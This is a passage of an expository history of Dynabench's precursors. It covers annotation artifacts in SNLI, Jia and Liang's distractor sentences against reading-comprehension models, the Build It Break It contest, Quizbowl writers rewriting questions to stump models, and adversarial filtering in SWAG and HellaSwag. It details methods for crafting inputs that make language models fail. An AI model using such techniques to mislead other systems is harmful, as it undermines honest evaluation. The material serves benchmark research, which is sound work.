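# The precursors of Dynabench: Build It Break It, Trick Me If You Can and adversarial filtering

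## Why fixed test sets came to be doubted, and what Dynabench took over

Dynabench is a web platform on which people try to write examples that a language model gets wrong. Facebook AI, now Meta AI, launched it on 24 September 2020 with four tasks: natural language inference (deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither), question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Its makers wanted an alternative to static benchmarks, which test every model on the same items. Several research groups had already tested most of its ideas separately between 2017 and 2019, in a contest where linguists tried to break language systems, in quiz questions that trivia writers revised to stump a machine, in multiple-choice tests from which a program removed the easy wrong answers, and in a study where crowd workers tried to get offensive messages past a filter.

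Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe a cycle of four steps, which together make up a round. A person writes an example and gives the right label for it. The model answers at once, and the writer sees how much probability it assigned to each label. Other people then check the writer's label, since a correct answer would be counted as an error if the label were wrong. Finally, the examples go into new test sets and into the training data for a stronger model, which becomes the next target. Meta AI's launch announcement, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), gives the example of a diner who calls the tacos "to die for" and adds that it "stinks" not to be able to come back soon. The review is glowing, but a model that relies on single words may well label it negative.

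The platform's main measure is the validated model error rate, the share of human-written examples on which human checkers confirmed a model error. In the 2021 figures, it ranged from 33.24% for inference to 43.90% for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues warn against using it to compare tasks, because the models and writing interfaces differed. The rate must also depend on the writers' skill. Facebook later handed the platform to MLCommons, a consortium that runs machine-learning benchmarks. MLCommons counted more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 contributed examples.

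### Testing on more of the same

Researchers usually test a language system by collecting a large set of items, training the system on most of them and testing it on the rest. The training and test items then come from the same source, so the test score is a fair estimate only of how the system will do on further items from that source.

Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, argue that under this arrangement systems learn to ignore whatever is rare, and the test then hides the problem. They give the example of negation. If the verdict of one film review in fifty depends on the word "not", a system that ignores the word loses at most two percentage points of accuracy, both in training and in the test, so its builders have little reason to fix it. Nor will they find the fault by examining the system's errors if the examples they examine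 come from the same data. Small children, by contrast, make fine distinctions of which they have heard hardly any examples. Ettinger and colleagues recall a 2016 workshop at which some panelists admitted that they could probably break any language system with very little effort. They add that users of a released system will try to break it anyway, for fun.

Kiela and colleagues chose to collect attacks because they thought the worst case more informative than the average one for systems that deal with people in critical settings. A few rare failures may not matter much to someone who wants to know how a system typically performs. Kiela and colleagues also conceded that a dataset made up only of attacks may look unlike anything people normally write, and they preferred to evaluate systems on both attacks and ordinary text.

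Researchers had begun looking for models' unknown errors some years earlier. In *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper expanded into a journal article in 2015, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid web workers to find pages that a hate-speech filter misjudged. They paid more when the filter was more confident in its mistake. Of the pages the workers submitted, 27% exposed an error, compared with 9% of the pages people inspected in a sample spread evenly over the filter's confidence scores.

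### Half a question is enough

Same-source testing can hide rare failures. Worse, a system can score high without doing the task at all if the people who wrote the items unintentionally left patterns, in word choice or length for instance, that give away the right answer. Researchers call these patterns annotation artifacts.

The clearest demonstration concerns the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which much of the field used for training and testing. Crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences about it (the hypotheses): one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence was that there are at least three people on the dock, the possible one was that she is selling the sticks to help provide for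 her family, and the false one was that she is not taking money for any of them.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise there is no inference to make, so the classifier should have done about as well as always picking the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI. The classifier was right 67.0% of the time. On MultiNLI, a successor corpus with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35% for the most common label.

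The clues came from shortcuts that people took to work fast. To contradict a caption, workers tended to use "nobody", "no" or "never". To write a sentence that the caption implied, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or simply deleted words. In 8.8% of the implied sentences, every word also appears in the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others. To write something merely possible, they added a purpose or a reason, which made those sentences longer. Their median length was nine words, while 60% of the implied sentences had seven or fewer. The instructions probably prompted some of these habits. In the sample item that workers saw, two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors", and both words are among the strongest signs of an implied sentence in the finished corpus.

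To test whether three leading models also used these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard). The best of the three scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap is good evidence that the models relied on artifacts, though items without a give-away word may be harder for other reasons too. Since 72.7% is still far above chance, the models had learned some inference, but less than their overall scores implied.

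Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat the commonest-label baseline on six of them, with 69.0% on SNLI. On one, a dataset about the roles that people and things play in an event, it scored 86.6% and so outdid the best published system, which had the premise to work with and reached 80.6%. To find the give-aways, they computed for each word w and label l the share

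p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

that is, how many of the word's occurrences fall in hypotheses with that label. If the share is close to 1, the word alone all but settles the answer. On the other four datasets the model gained nothing, so the fault does not lie in the task itself. Poliak and colleagues found no neat rule that ties it to the way a dataset came about, but the largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two for which people had written the hypotheses to order.

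These artifacts have lasted longer than the models of 2018. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, a 2026 paper, still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model. Having language models write the items instead of crowd workers has not solved the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on such data. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did much better on another's than on SNLI, a hint that the models produce similar patterns.

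Gururangan and colleagues saw that deleting the easy items may not fix a dataset. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in the other two classes and becomes a clue that an item is not a contradiction. They suggested intervening while people are still writing, for example with a system that flags items built on an overused trick. Dynabench gives writers much the same signal when it shows them that the model has answered correctly.

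### One added sentence

Artifacts show that a model could pass a test by using a shortcut. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) showed that someone could also use such a shortcut to make a model fail. It used SQuAD, a benchmark of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a passage copied from the paragraph. The best system at the time had an F1 score of 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and here gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

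Their method adds one sentence to the end of the paragraph and leaves the question and its answer unchanged. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program first changes the key words, so that ABC becomes NBC and domestic becomes foreign. It then picks a fake answer of the right grammatical type, in this case Central Park, and combines it with the altered question to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers correct the grammar, and other workers remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer. The program then chooses from the remaining sentences, up to five per question, and keeps the one that most worsens the target model's answer.

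When Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage, the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. One system had correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. It changed its answer to Jeff Dean after they added a sentence about a quarterback of that name who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". They also tested four systems with ungrammatical strings of ten words, which lowered the average F1 to 6.7.

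A test like this is only fair if people pass it. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but part of that drop reflects ordinary mistakes, because the procedure keeps the worst result out of several tries. With one randomly chosen sentence added to each paragraph, people scored 89.2, while the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely scored between 39 and 47. The added sentences would not appear in an encyclopedia, so these scores don't predict everyday performance. But they show that the systems could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it.

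Another result that bears directly on Dynabench is that examples chosen to defeat one model can also defeat others, though how well they transfer depends on the kind of attack. Sentences chosen to hurt a system called Match-LSTM lowered the score of another, an ensemble of BiDAF models, from 80.0 to 39.1, close to the 34.2 it scored on sentences chosen against itself. The ungrammatical strings transferred poorly. Those that cut Match-LSTM's score to 7.6 left the BiDAF ensemble at 60.9.

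Jia and Liang also trained a BiDAF model on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score under attack doubled, from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the score fell back to 39.2, against 34.3 for the model without the extra training. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a handful of names as answers. A model can therefore learn the patterns of a fixed attack, just as it can learn those of a fixed test set. This is a strong argument for using attackers who adapt, and for running more than one round.

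### A contest for programmers

The phrase "build it, break it, fix it" comes from computer security. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) describe a contest they designed because existing security competitions rewarded people for breaking software but hardly ever for building it well. The contest has three phases of about two weeks each.

In the first phase, teams write a program to a published specification, such as a cash machine and a bank that must exchange messages safely over a network. Each required correctness test that the program passes earns a fixed number of points, M. Optional tests earn M/2, and speed or storage tests earn from 0 to M, depending on where the program falls between the worst and the best entry. In the second phase, other teams read the source code and submit test cases that expose bugs. For ordinary bugs, judging is automatic, and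 a test case counts if a reference program passes it and the attacked program fails it. In the third phase, the builders fix the bugs. If one fix clears several failing tests, the organisers count those tests as one bug and deduct points once.

Builders lose M/2 points for a plain correctness bug, M for a memory crash and 2M for a security hole. Breakers gain the points that builders lose, but teams that find the same bug share them. If four teams report the same security hole, each gets M/2, the same as a team gets for being the only one to find a plain correctness bug. Together with a cap on test cases per program, this sharing encourages breakers to search widely and look for bugs that others will miss.

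In 2015 three such contests drew 116 teams. The 68 teams in the spring contest submitted 24,796 test cases, of which the reference program automatically rejected 15,314. Breakers who had also built a qualifying program were significantly more likely to find a security bug, but this correlation may only mean that strong programmers are good at both building and breaking.

Ettinger and colleagues modeled their Build It Break It language task on the contest, keeping the building and breaking phases but replacing repairs with scoring. They could not carry over the reference program, because no such program can rule on whether a sentence is positive or a hypothesis follows from a premise, so someone has to judge. Dynabench therefore includes human checkers in its cycle, which is part of why Kiela and colleagues expected dynamic benchmarks to cost more than ordinary ones.

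### Whom the makers credited

Meta AI acknowledged in the launch announcement that others had explored the ideas before. It traced them to its own earlier work on Mechanical Turker Descent, a game for training language agents, and then on the Adversarial NLI dataset and the dialogue-safety study. It also named work from elsewhere: Build It Break It, Beat the AI (a question-answering study) and Trick Me If You Can (the work with trivia writers). It claimed that Dynabench was new in its large scale, its many tasks and its single platform.

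The 2021 Dynabench paper by Kiela and colleagues gives a somewhat different list of precursors, which includes Beat the Machine and omits Trick Me If You Can. The "Wallace et al. (2019)" in its reference list is a paper on universal triggers, short strings of words that cause a model to make errors on many inputs, and should not be confused with Trick Me If You Can. The Dynabench paper cites Build It Break It only as evidence that systems represent language poorly, and does not mention it in the passage on earlier human-and-model loops.

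Neither the Dynabench announcement nor the paper mentions SWAG or HellaSwag, the two datasets that made adversarial filtering known. Four of the paper's authors knew of both, having also worked on *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which lists them among datasets with an adversarial component. *Adversarial NLI* also traces Build It Break It from a programming contest to a language edition and then to dialogue safety, and credits the work with trivia experts in *Trick Me If You Can*. Adversarial filtering is therefore a precursor of Dynabench more because the ideas are similar than because Dynabench acknowledged it. Both use a trained model's mistakes to decide which material to keep, but in adversarial filtering a program searches for those mistakes, while on Dynabench people do.

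## People who write examples to defeat a model: Build It Break It and Trick Me If You Can

Build It Break It, The Language Edition and Trick Me If You Can both had people write examples to expose a model's mistakes. In the first, a contest that Ettinger and colleagues ran for a workshop in 2017, the writers saw only a list of answers the systems had already given, while in the second they saw the model's answers as they typed.

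### One small change per sentence

The contest's main task was sentiment analysis, which here meant deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In the first phase, builders trained systems on 6,921 labeled sentences and ran them on 500 new ones. In the second, breakers received the systems' answers to those 500 sentences, but not the systems themselves. They then took sentences from another set of 500 and changed each in one small, deliberate way, so that the original and the altered version formed a minimal pair. In the third phase, the builders ran their systems on the pairs and submitted the answers.

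Ettinger and colleagues illustrated what they wanted with the pair "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!" Both sentences are positive, but a simple system may read "mad" as negative. A pair breaks a system if the system gets exactly one sentence right. In this example, the word "mad" would almost certainly be the cause of the error. If the system gets both sentences wrong, the pair doesn't show where the system's ability ends, and the breakers get no credit.

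The score of a breaker team j is

score(j) = (1/N) × Σᵢ acc(i) × break(i, j) / |D(j)|,

where N is the number of systems, acc(i) is the share of the 500 development sentences that system i got right, break(i, j) is the number of the team's pairs that break system i, and |D(j)| is the number of pairs the team submitted. Suppose a team submits 100 pairs against two systems. The first has an accuracy of 0.8 and 30 pairs break it, which gives 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24. The second has an accuracy of 0.6 and 50 pairs break it, which gives 0.30. The team's score is the mean, 0.27, or 27 on the contest's scale. Breaking a good system therefore earns more than breaking a poor one.

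Utrecht University won with a score of 31.17, ahead of Ohio State University with 28.66. Both teams wrote their changes by hand, drawing on grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world. The University of Melbourne scored 19.28 with a largely automatic method, in which a program learned which words to replace and people checked the grammar and the labels. VTeX, a company in Vilnius, scored 7.48. It used a neural network to rewrite the sentences and picked 100 of the results by hand. Melbourne's pairs did as well as the handmade ones against only one system, a network that Melbourne had built.

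One of Ohio State's pairs defeated all six systems. The original review called a film a bizarre exercise "a little too willing" to swoon in its own weird embrace, and the team changed this to "just willing enough". Every system labeled both versions negative. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that the systems could not interpret the effect of "just … enough" in a negative context, but said they would want several pairs testing the same point to be sure. The altered review's positive label is debatable, since the review still calls the film bizarre and sometimes repulsive.

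### Two rankings of the same builders

For builders, the organisers computed both an average F1 score over all the sentences and the share of pairs that broke the system. The two measures disagree:

| System | Average F1 | Pairs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman (counts of words and word pairs) | 0.528 | 25.43% |
| Phrase-based convolutional network | 0.518 | 24.39% |
| Bag of n-grams (runs of up to three words) | 0.510 | 24.74% |
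| Sentence-based convolutional network | 0.490 | 28.57% |
| Dynamic convolutional network | 0.483 | 25.09% |
| Recursive neural tensor network | 0.457 | 25.96% |

Strawman, which its maker meant as a naive baseline, ranks first by F1 and fourth by broken pairs. The dynamic network ranks fifth by F1 and third by broken pairs.

A pair breaks a system only if the system gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so a less accurate system can be broken less often. The Utrecht team changed a film's moments of "emotional power" to moments of "emotional pain" and labeled both versions positive. Strawman got the first right and the second wrong, so the pair broke it. The recursive network got both wrong, so the pair did not break it. Over ten pairs, a system that gets both sentences right in seven pairs and one right in three answers 17 of 20 sentences correctly, and 30% of the pairs break it.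 A system that gets both right in four pairs, one right in two and neither right in four answers only 10 correctly, but 20% of the pairs break it.

This seems to have happened often. If the systems had erred only in broken pairs, they would have labeled about seven in eight sentences correctly, and F1 scores near 0.5 would be hard to explain. A pair also counts as broken if the system fails on the original sentence and gets the altered one right, so not every break is a success for the breaker. The breaking share is useful for choosing pairs to study, but it is a poor measure of a system's quality.

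Ettinger and colleagues reported several faults in the contest. They found some of the breakers' labels questionable and wanted outside checks, at least on labels that a builder or a rival breaker contested. Some pairs were not minimal enough because the breakers had rewritten too much of the sentence. A second task, in which systems had to find the words in a sentence that answer a question about one of its verbs, attracted no outside builder, so the organisers supplied the only system. They also supplied three of the six sentiment systems. They blamed the low turnout on a tight schedule, and thought that people may be reluctant to hand over work for others to break.

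### Quiz writers with the model in view

For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) turned to Quizbowl writers, who already wrote hard questions for pleasure. Quizbowl is an academic quiz in which a moderator reads a paragraph of clues aloud and the first player to recognize the answer "buzzes" to interrupt. The clues run from hard to easy, so that the player who knows most can buzz first. But writers judge difficulty by what people find hard, which can be easy for a program. A question about *Madama Butterfly* may open with the title of an aria, which few players know by heart but a program can look up. Similarly, the word "martensite" appeared only in questions whose answer was steel, so a program could answer them from that word alone.

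The researchers gave these writers an interface with a model in the loop, meaning that the model answered as they wrote. The interface showed the model's five best guesses and the point in the text where it first had the right answer. It also highlighted the words that most influenced the guess. Writers tried to make that point come as late as possible in the text, or to keep the model from getting the answer at all. They could also give up and submit an ordinary question. One writer repeatedly rephrased a question about the politician Huey Long, and the model answered "Huey Long" every time.

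There were two target models. One was a retrieval system, which searched a text collection for passages that share words with the question. The other was a neural network that turned each word into a list of numbers, its vector, and read the vectors in order. For the network, the importance of word i was

importance(i) = (∂f/∂vᵢ) · vᵢ,

where f is the probability of the predicted answer and vᵢ is the word's vector. The derivative ∂f/∂vᵢ measures how fast the probability changes as each number in the vector changes. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products estimates how far the probability would fall if the vector were set to zero, which is roughly like deleting the word. If the vector is (2, −1) and the derivative is (0.10, 0.05), the importance is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, a fall of about 15 percentage points. The estimate assumes that f changes along a straight line,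 so it is rough, but it is quick enough to update while someone types. For the retrieval system, the search engine supplied the highlights by scoring the words that matched.

Wallace and colleagues show how a writer revised a question about Johannes Brahms. The first draft says that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed the composer some pieces on which he based his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The system answers correctly almost at once, because Pohl's name is on Brahms's Wikipedia page. The writer replaces the name with Pohl's post, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and adds that the theme may be by Ignaz Pleyel. The system then answers Chopin. But the next sentence mentions the *Variations* by name, which lets the system answer correctly again, so the writer translates the title into German, and the system fails.

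The first of those edits requires some knowledge of music history. The second only avoids an exact string match, and would not work against a system that could recognize the German title. The whole collection has the same mixture. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% used paraphrase, 26% used clues that were missing from the models' sources, and 25% needed several steps of reasoning (a question could fall into more than one category). One of the reasoning clues describes the man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech. The correct answer is Abraham Lincoln, but the model answered Martin Luther King Jr.

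### People against machines, 2018

The collection contained 1,213 questions by 115 writers, 807 written against the retrieval system and 406 against the neural network. To check that the questions were fair, the researchers had experienced players answer 60 of them, mixed with 60 from a national high school championship. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also buzzed earlier on the adversarial questions, with 41.6% of the text remaining compared with 28.3% on the ordinary ones, and that difference was significant. At least in this sample, the writers had made the questions harder for machines without making them harder for people.

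The researchers also tested a simple model that no writer had targeted, a deep averaging network, which averages the word vectors. When given the full question, it answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 32.4% of those from the first round of writing, in which writers attacked just the retrieval system.

A live match showed the same thing. In 2017, a system from the company Studio Ousia beat a team of expert players 475 to 200 on ordinary questions. It later lost 300 to 30 to a human team of similar strength on forty questions written to defeat the retrieval system. The Ousia system was stronger than the one the writers had practiced on, according to QANTA's *Competitions*, the project's history of the matches it runs. At a later event, seven human teams played machines on more than 400 questions written against the neural network, and the humans won every match.

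However, transfer worked in only one direction. Questions written against the retrieval system also hurt both neural models, while those written against the neural network did little harm to the retrieval system. Wallace and colleagues suggest that this is because the attackers changed different things. A retrieval system depends on particular words, above all names, so its attackers removed names. In their questions, 35% of the names had occurred in training questions with the same answer, compared with 46% in ordinary questions. Neural networks rely on those names too, but the neural network's attackers left most of them in place (44%) and made it fail with unusual phrasing or unfamiliar material.

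In a question about Tiananmen Square, the network recognized the answer from the words "World Economic Herald". It no longer buzzed there after the writer added a clue about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster of communist leaders with less and less facial hair. Retrieval systems largely ignore such novel clues, and "World Economic Herald" was still in the text. This fits Jia and Liang's finding that misleading sentences transferred far better than ungrammatical strings. An attack is more likely to transfer if it removes evidence that every model needs.

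### How long the questions stayed hard

The same research group later asked how one can tell whether a dataset is still adversarial. Comparing the accuracy of people and models is not enough, because a badly written question also produces wrong answers. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turned to item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions together. The probability that person or model i answers question j correctly is

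p = σ(γⱼ(βᵢ − θⱼ)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where β is skill, θ is difficulty and γ is how sharply the question separates strong from weak. If skill equals difficulty, p is one half. With θ = 0.5 and γ = 1, a person of skill 1 has a 62% chance and a model of skill 0 has a 38% chance. The margin, μ, is the difference, 0.24. Their measure, AdvScore, is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

Here δ measures how much expert players differ in their chances of answering the question correctly, so doubtful questions lose points. The bonus κ rises from 0 toward 1 as γ grows. A dataset's score is the average over its questions, and a negative score means skilled models do better than skilled people.

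Against ten models released up to 2024, Trick Me If You Can scored 0.13, from an average margin of 0.09. It had been the most adversarial of the four datasets against the 2020 model, but its score then dropped sharply. Two others, a fact-checking set and a set of two-step general knowledge questions, had had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA scored highest, at 0.31. Sung and colleagues had collected its 182 questions themselves with a similar interface, under a Dynabench grant from Meta AI. AdvQA's top score is weak evidence for their way of writing questions, because they also designed the measure. The decline of the older sets is more convincing, since one of the group, Jordan Boyd-Graber, had helped create Trick Me If You Can.

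Even an AdvScore of 0.13 overstates how adversarial the old questions are, because AdvScore compares skilled people with the average of the better models, not with the best one. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) report in *GRACE* that GPT-4 answered 80% of the Trick Me questions correctly after only 60% of the clues. They had expert writers produce 243 new questions with GPT-3.5 in the loop, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered only 52% and 54% of these correctly with every clue revealed. So the method still worked, and the new questions were hard even for models stronger than the one the writers had seen.

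Yet these questions no longer guaranteed that people would win. According to the win tables of QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*, which used them at three sites, GPT-4o won 14 of its 18 games against human teams, GPT-4 won 9 of 18, and the much smaller Mistral model won 3 of 20. The strongest human teams still outplayed the models, mainly because they were better at judging when they knew the answer. GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed in with wrong answers far more often than people did. When a question about Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston, GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while the human players waited and got it right.

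For the 2025 tournaments, the organisers put people and AI systems on the same teams. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 24 matches with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the team questions, the players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and those of a randomly chosen AI teammate 59.4%. After seeing the AI answers and discussing them, the teams were right 81.7% of the time. In the part of the game where players race to buzz, however, people were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes, compared with 29.4% for the AI agents. One agent buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence after hearing about a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat, when the correct answer was Christ.

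These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2018, because the writers now aimed to make the team questions hard for people as well. An adversarial example is supposed to be one that people get right and models get wrong. The team questions as a whole did not meet that standard, though some individual questions did. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* gives the example of a question about paintings by René Magritte, on which people often arrived at "apple" about halfway through, while several AI systems settled on wrong answers such as "skull".

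In 2026 the contest added pictures to the clues, and QANTA again asked for questions that would be hard for AI but that experts could solve. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the entry with the highest overall score on the leaderboard. It buzzed on 94.2% of the questions and was right on 72.5% of those. Because the contest rewarded efficiency, the entry answered these questions with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that cost 14 cents for the whole test. We can therefore infer little from its errors about how the strongest models of 2026 would have done.

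## Wrong answers chosen by a machine: adversarial filtering in SWAG and HellaSwag

In adversarial filtering, a program searches for difficult examples, as people did in Build It Break It and Trick Me If You Can. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to counter annotation artifacts. A language model wrote a large number of wrong answers, and a classifier removed the ones that were easy to identify as wrong.

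SWAG is a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next. Each question gives one sentence and the first words of a second, and the model chooses among four endings. In one question, a woman on a stage sits down at a piano. The right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and one wrong ending is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. The sentences come from captions of YouTube clips and films, and the right ending is taken from the next caption rather than written for the test. Zellers and colleagues count the task as natural language inference, although the right ending does not strictly follow from the context.

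### One pass of the filter

For each context, a language model writes 1,023 different endings. The program picks nine of them as the current wrong answers and keeps the rest in reserve. It then splits the contexts at random, trains a classifier on 80% of them to tell true endings from machine-written ones, and uses it to score the endings of the other 20%.

Let f(x⁺) be the classifier's score for the true ending and f(x⁻ⱼ) its score for wrong ending j, where a higher score means that the ending looks more genuine. Ending j is easy if

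f(x⁺) > f(x⁻ⱼ).

The program swaps up to two easy endings per context for endings from the reserve. Ending k may replace ending j if

f(x⁻ₖ) > f(x⁻ⱼ).

Take an invented context, "A man cracks an egg into a hot pan. He …", with three wrong endings in use and two in reserve:

| Ending | Score | Before the pass | After the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| stirs it with a spatula (true) | 0.70 | in use | in use |
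| A: eats the pan with a fork | 0.20 | in use | reserve |
| B: smiles at the stove | 0.55 | in use | reserve |
| C: pours the pan into the egg | 0.80 | in use | in use |
| D: lifts the kitchen with a spoon | 0.75 | reserve | in use |
| E: stirs the plate until it sings | 0.60 | reserve | in use |

A and B score below 0.70, so they are easy. D can replace A, since 0.75 > 0.20, and E can replace B, since 0.60 > 0.55. The true ending drops from second to third by score among the four in use. E is still easy, because a new ending only has to score higher than the one it replaces, but a later pass may remove it.

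The program then makes a new random split, trains a new classifier and repeats the procedure until the classifier's accuracy stops falling. Because the split changes every time, the finished questions should be hard for any division into training and test items. Jia and Liang's added sentences, by contrast, caused errors in models that had never trained on anything similar.

SWAG's classifier combined four small networks that used stylistic features, such as an ending's length, its common words and the probability the language model assigned to it. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance during filtering. Crowd workers then saw each true ending alongside five machine-written endings that had survived filtering, and picked the best two. A question entered the dataset with the true ending as its answer only if that ending was one of the two, which happened 73.7% of the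 time. Workers also threw out gibberish. The dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents per question.

On a sample of 100 questions, the majority vote of five crowd workers was right 88% of the time. The best model scored 59.2%. A simple word-counting classifier scored 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, whereas the same kind of classifier had reached 67% on SNLI without the premise. But a stronger network that saw only the endings scored about 43%, and Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained.

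### Traces the filter could not remove

BERT, a language model that Google released later in 2018, soon scored over 86% on SWAG, close to the human result. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how in a follow-up paper, *HellaSwag*. BERT scored 86.7% with the context and 74.8% without it. Shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than ten points. Even with no context and shuffled endings, it scored 60.4%, more than the 59.2% that the best model in the original SWAG paper scored on the intact questions. For most questions, then, BERT could choose the right ending without the context or even the order of the words.

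To find the source of the clues, Zellers and colleagues ran the filter again with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's old language model, BERT-Large's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%. On endings from GPT, a newer language model from OpenAI, it dropped below 30%. The filter can only swap one generated ending for another, which doesn't help if nearly all of them carry some trace of machine writing. SWAG's own filter had brought accuracy down to chance only because its classifier was too weak to detect the trace.

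HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. Of its 70,000 questions, 25,000 come from video captions and 45,000 from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. One of its wrong endings tells drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

The length of the endings strongly affected how hard the questions were for both models and people. On WikiHow, filtering cut BERT-Large's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, since a longer text gives a classifier more evidence. It also gives people more chances to notice nonsense. Before any human checking, people correctly answered 93.5% of the WikiHow questions, whose endings averaged 41 tokens (words or parts of words), but only 60% of the video questions, whose endings averaged 13. Zellers and colleagues described a "Goldilocks" zone, where the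 text is long enough for people to see the mistakes and short enough for the model to miss them. They chose two-sentence endings for WikiHow. For the video questions, they raised human accuracy to 94% through several rounds of replacing endings that workers found realistic.

On the finished test, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. The network that had led on SWAG with 59.2% scored 33.3%.

### A billion GPU-hours

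Zellers and colleagues tried to estimate how long HellaSwag would stay hard. They had no model stronger than BERT-Large to test, so they filtered the WikiHow questions with the weaker BERT-Base, which has a third as many parameters, and then tested BERT-Large on the result. BERT-Large scored 63%, and they concluded that a model stronger than the filter would do better but would not solve the task.

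The HellaSwag paper also plotted the accuracy of existing models against the computing time used to train them, and extended the line. On that trend, reaching human accuracy would take a billion hours on a fast graphics card of the time, or more than 100,000 years, unless algorithms or hardware improved.

The test with the weaker filter was a poor guide to later results. Zellers and colleagues' HellaSwag leaderboard lists BERT-Large at 47.3% under 19 May 2019 and RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT, at 85.2% under 25 July. Nearly four-fifths of the gap to human accuracy had closed in about two months. GPT-4 reached 95.3% in March 2023, 0.3 points below the human score. It beat people on the WikiHow questions (98.0% against 96.5%) but trailed them on the video questions (90.1% against 94.0%). The billion-hour figure was far off as a forecast of how long the benchmark would last.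 It is harder to judge as an estimate of the computing needed, because it assumed no better algorithms and OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing GPT-4 took.

The leaderboard closed to new entries in November 2024. By 2025, much smaller models scored about as high. Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion parameters, for example, answered 92% of the public validation questions correctly. Developers can still use HellaSwag to compare small models, but it no longer distinguishes between the strongest ones.

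Some of the rise may again have come from clues in the endings. Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, gave RoBERTa only the endings, without training it on either dataset. It picked the right ending 60.6% of the time on SWAG and 50.8% on HellaSwag, more than twice the rate of guessing. They suggest that a model trained on human writing assigns a higher probability to human writing.

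Zellers and colleagues had expected models to solve HellaSwag eventually. They wrote that benchmarks "must evolve together with the evolving state-of-the-art". In their view, when models solved one dataset, researchers should build another in the same format, using the best available models as generator and filter. The task itself would be solved only when that became impossible. This proposal is the part of the two papers closest to Dynabench, which runs a similar cycle with human writers. Unlike the human version, the automatic one needs a generator that makes mistakes people can see, so it produces fewer usable wrong endings as language models write better.

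### Removing questions instead of endings

Swapping endings works only if a program can write new ones. *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of pronoun understanding, introduced AFLite, a lighter filter that instead removes whole items from an existing dataset. AFLite also avoids retraining a large model on every pass.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analyzed the method and applied it more widely. A large model, trained on a small part of the data, turns every remaining item into a list of numbers once. The program then trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of these lists and computes, for each item i,

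p(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i,

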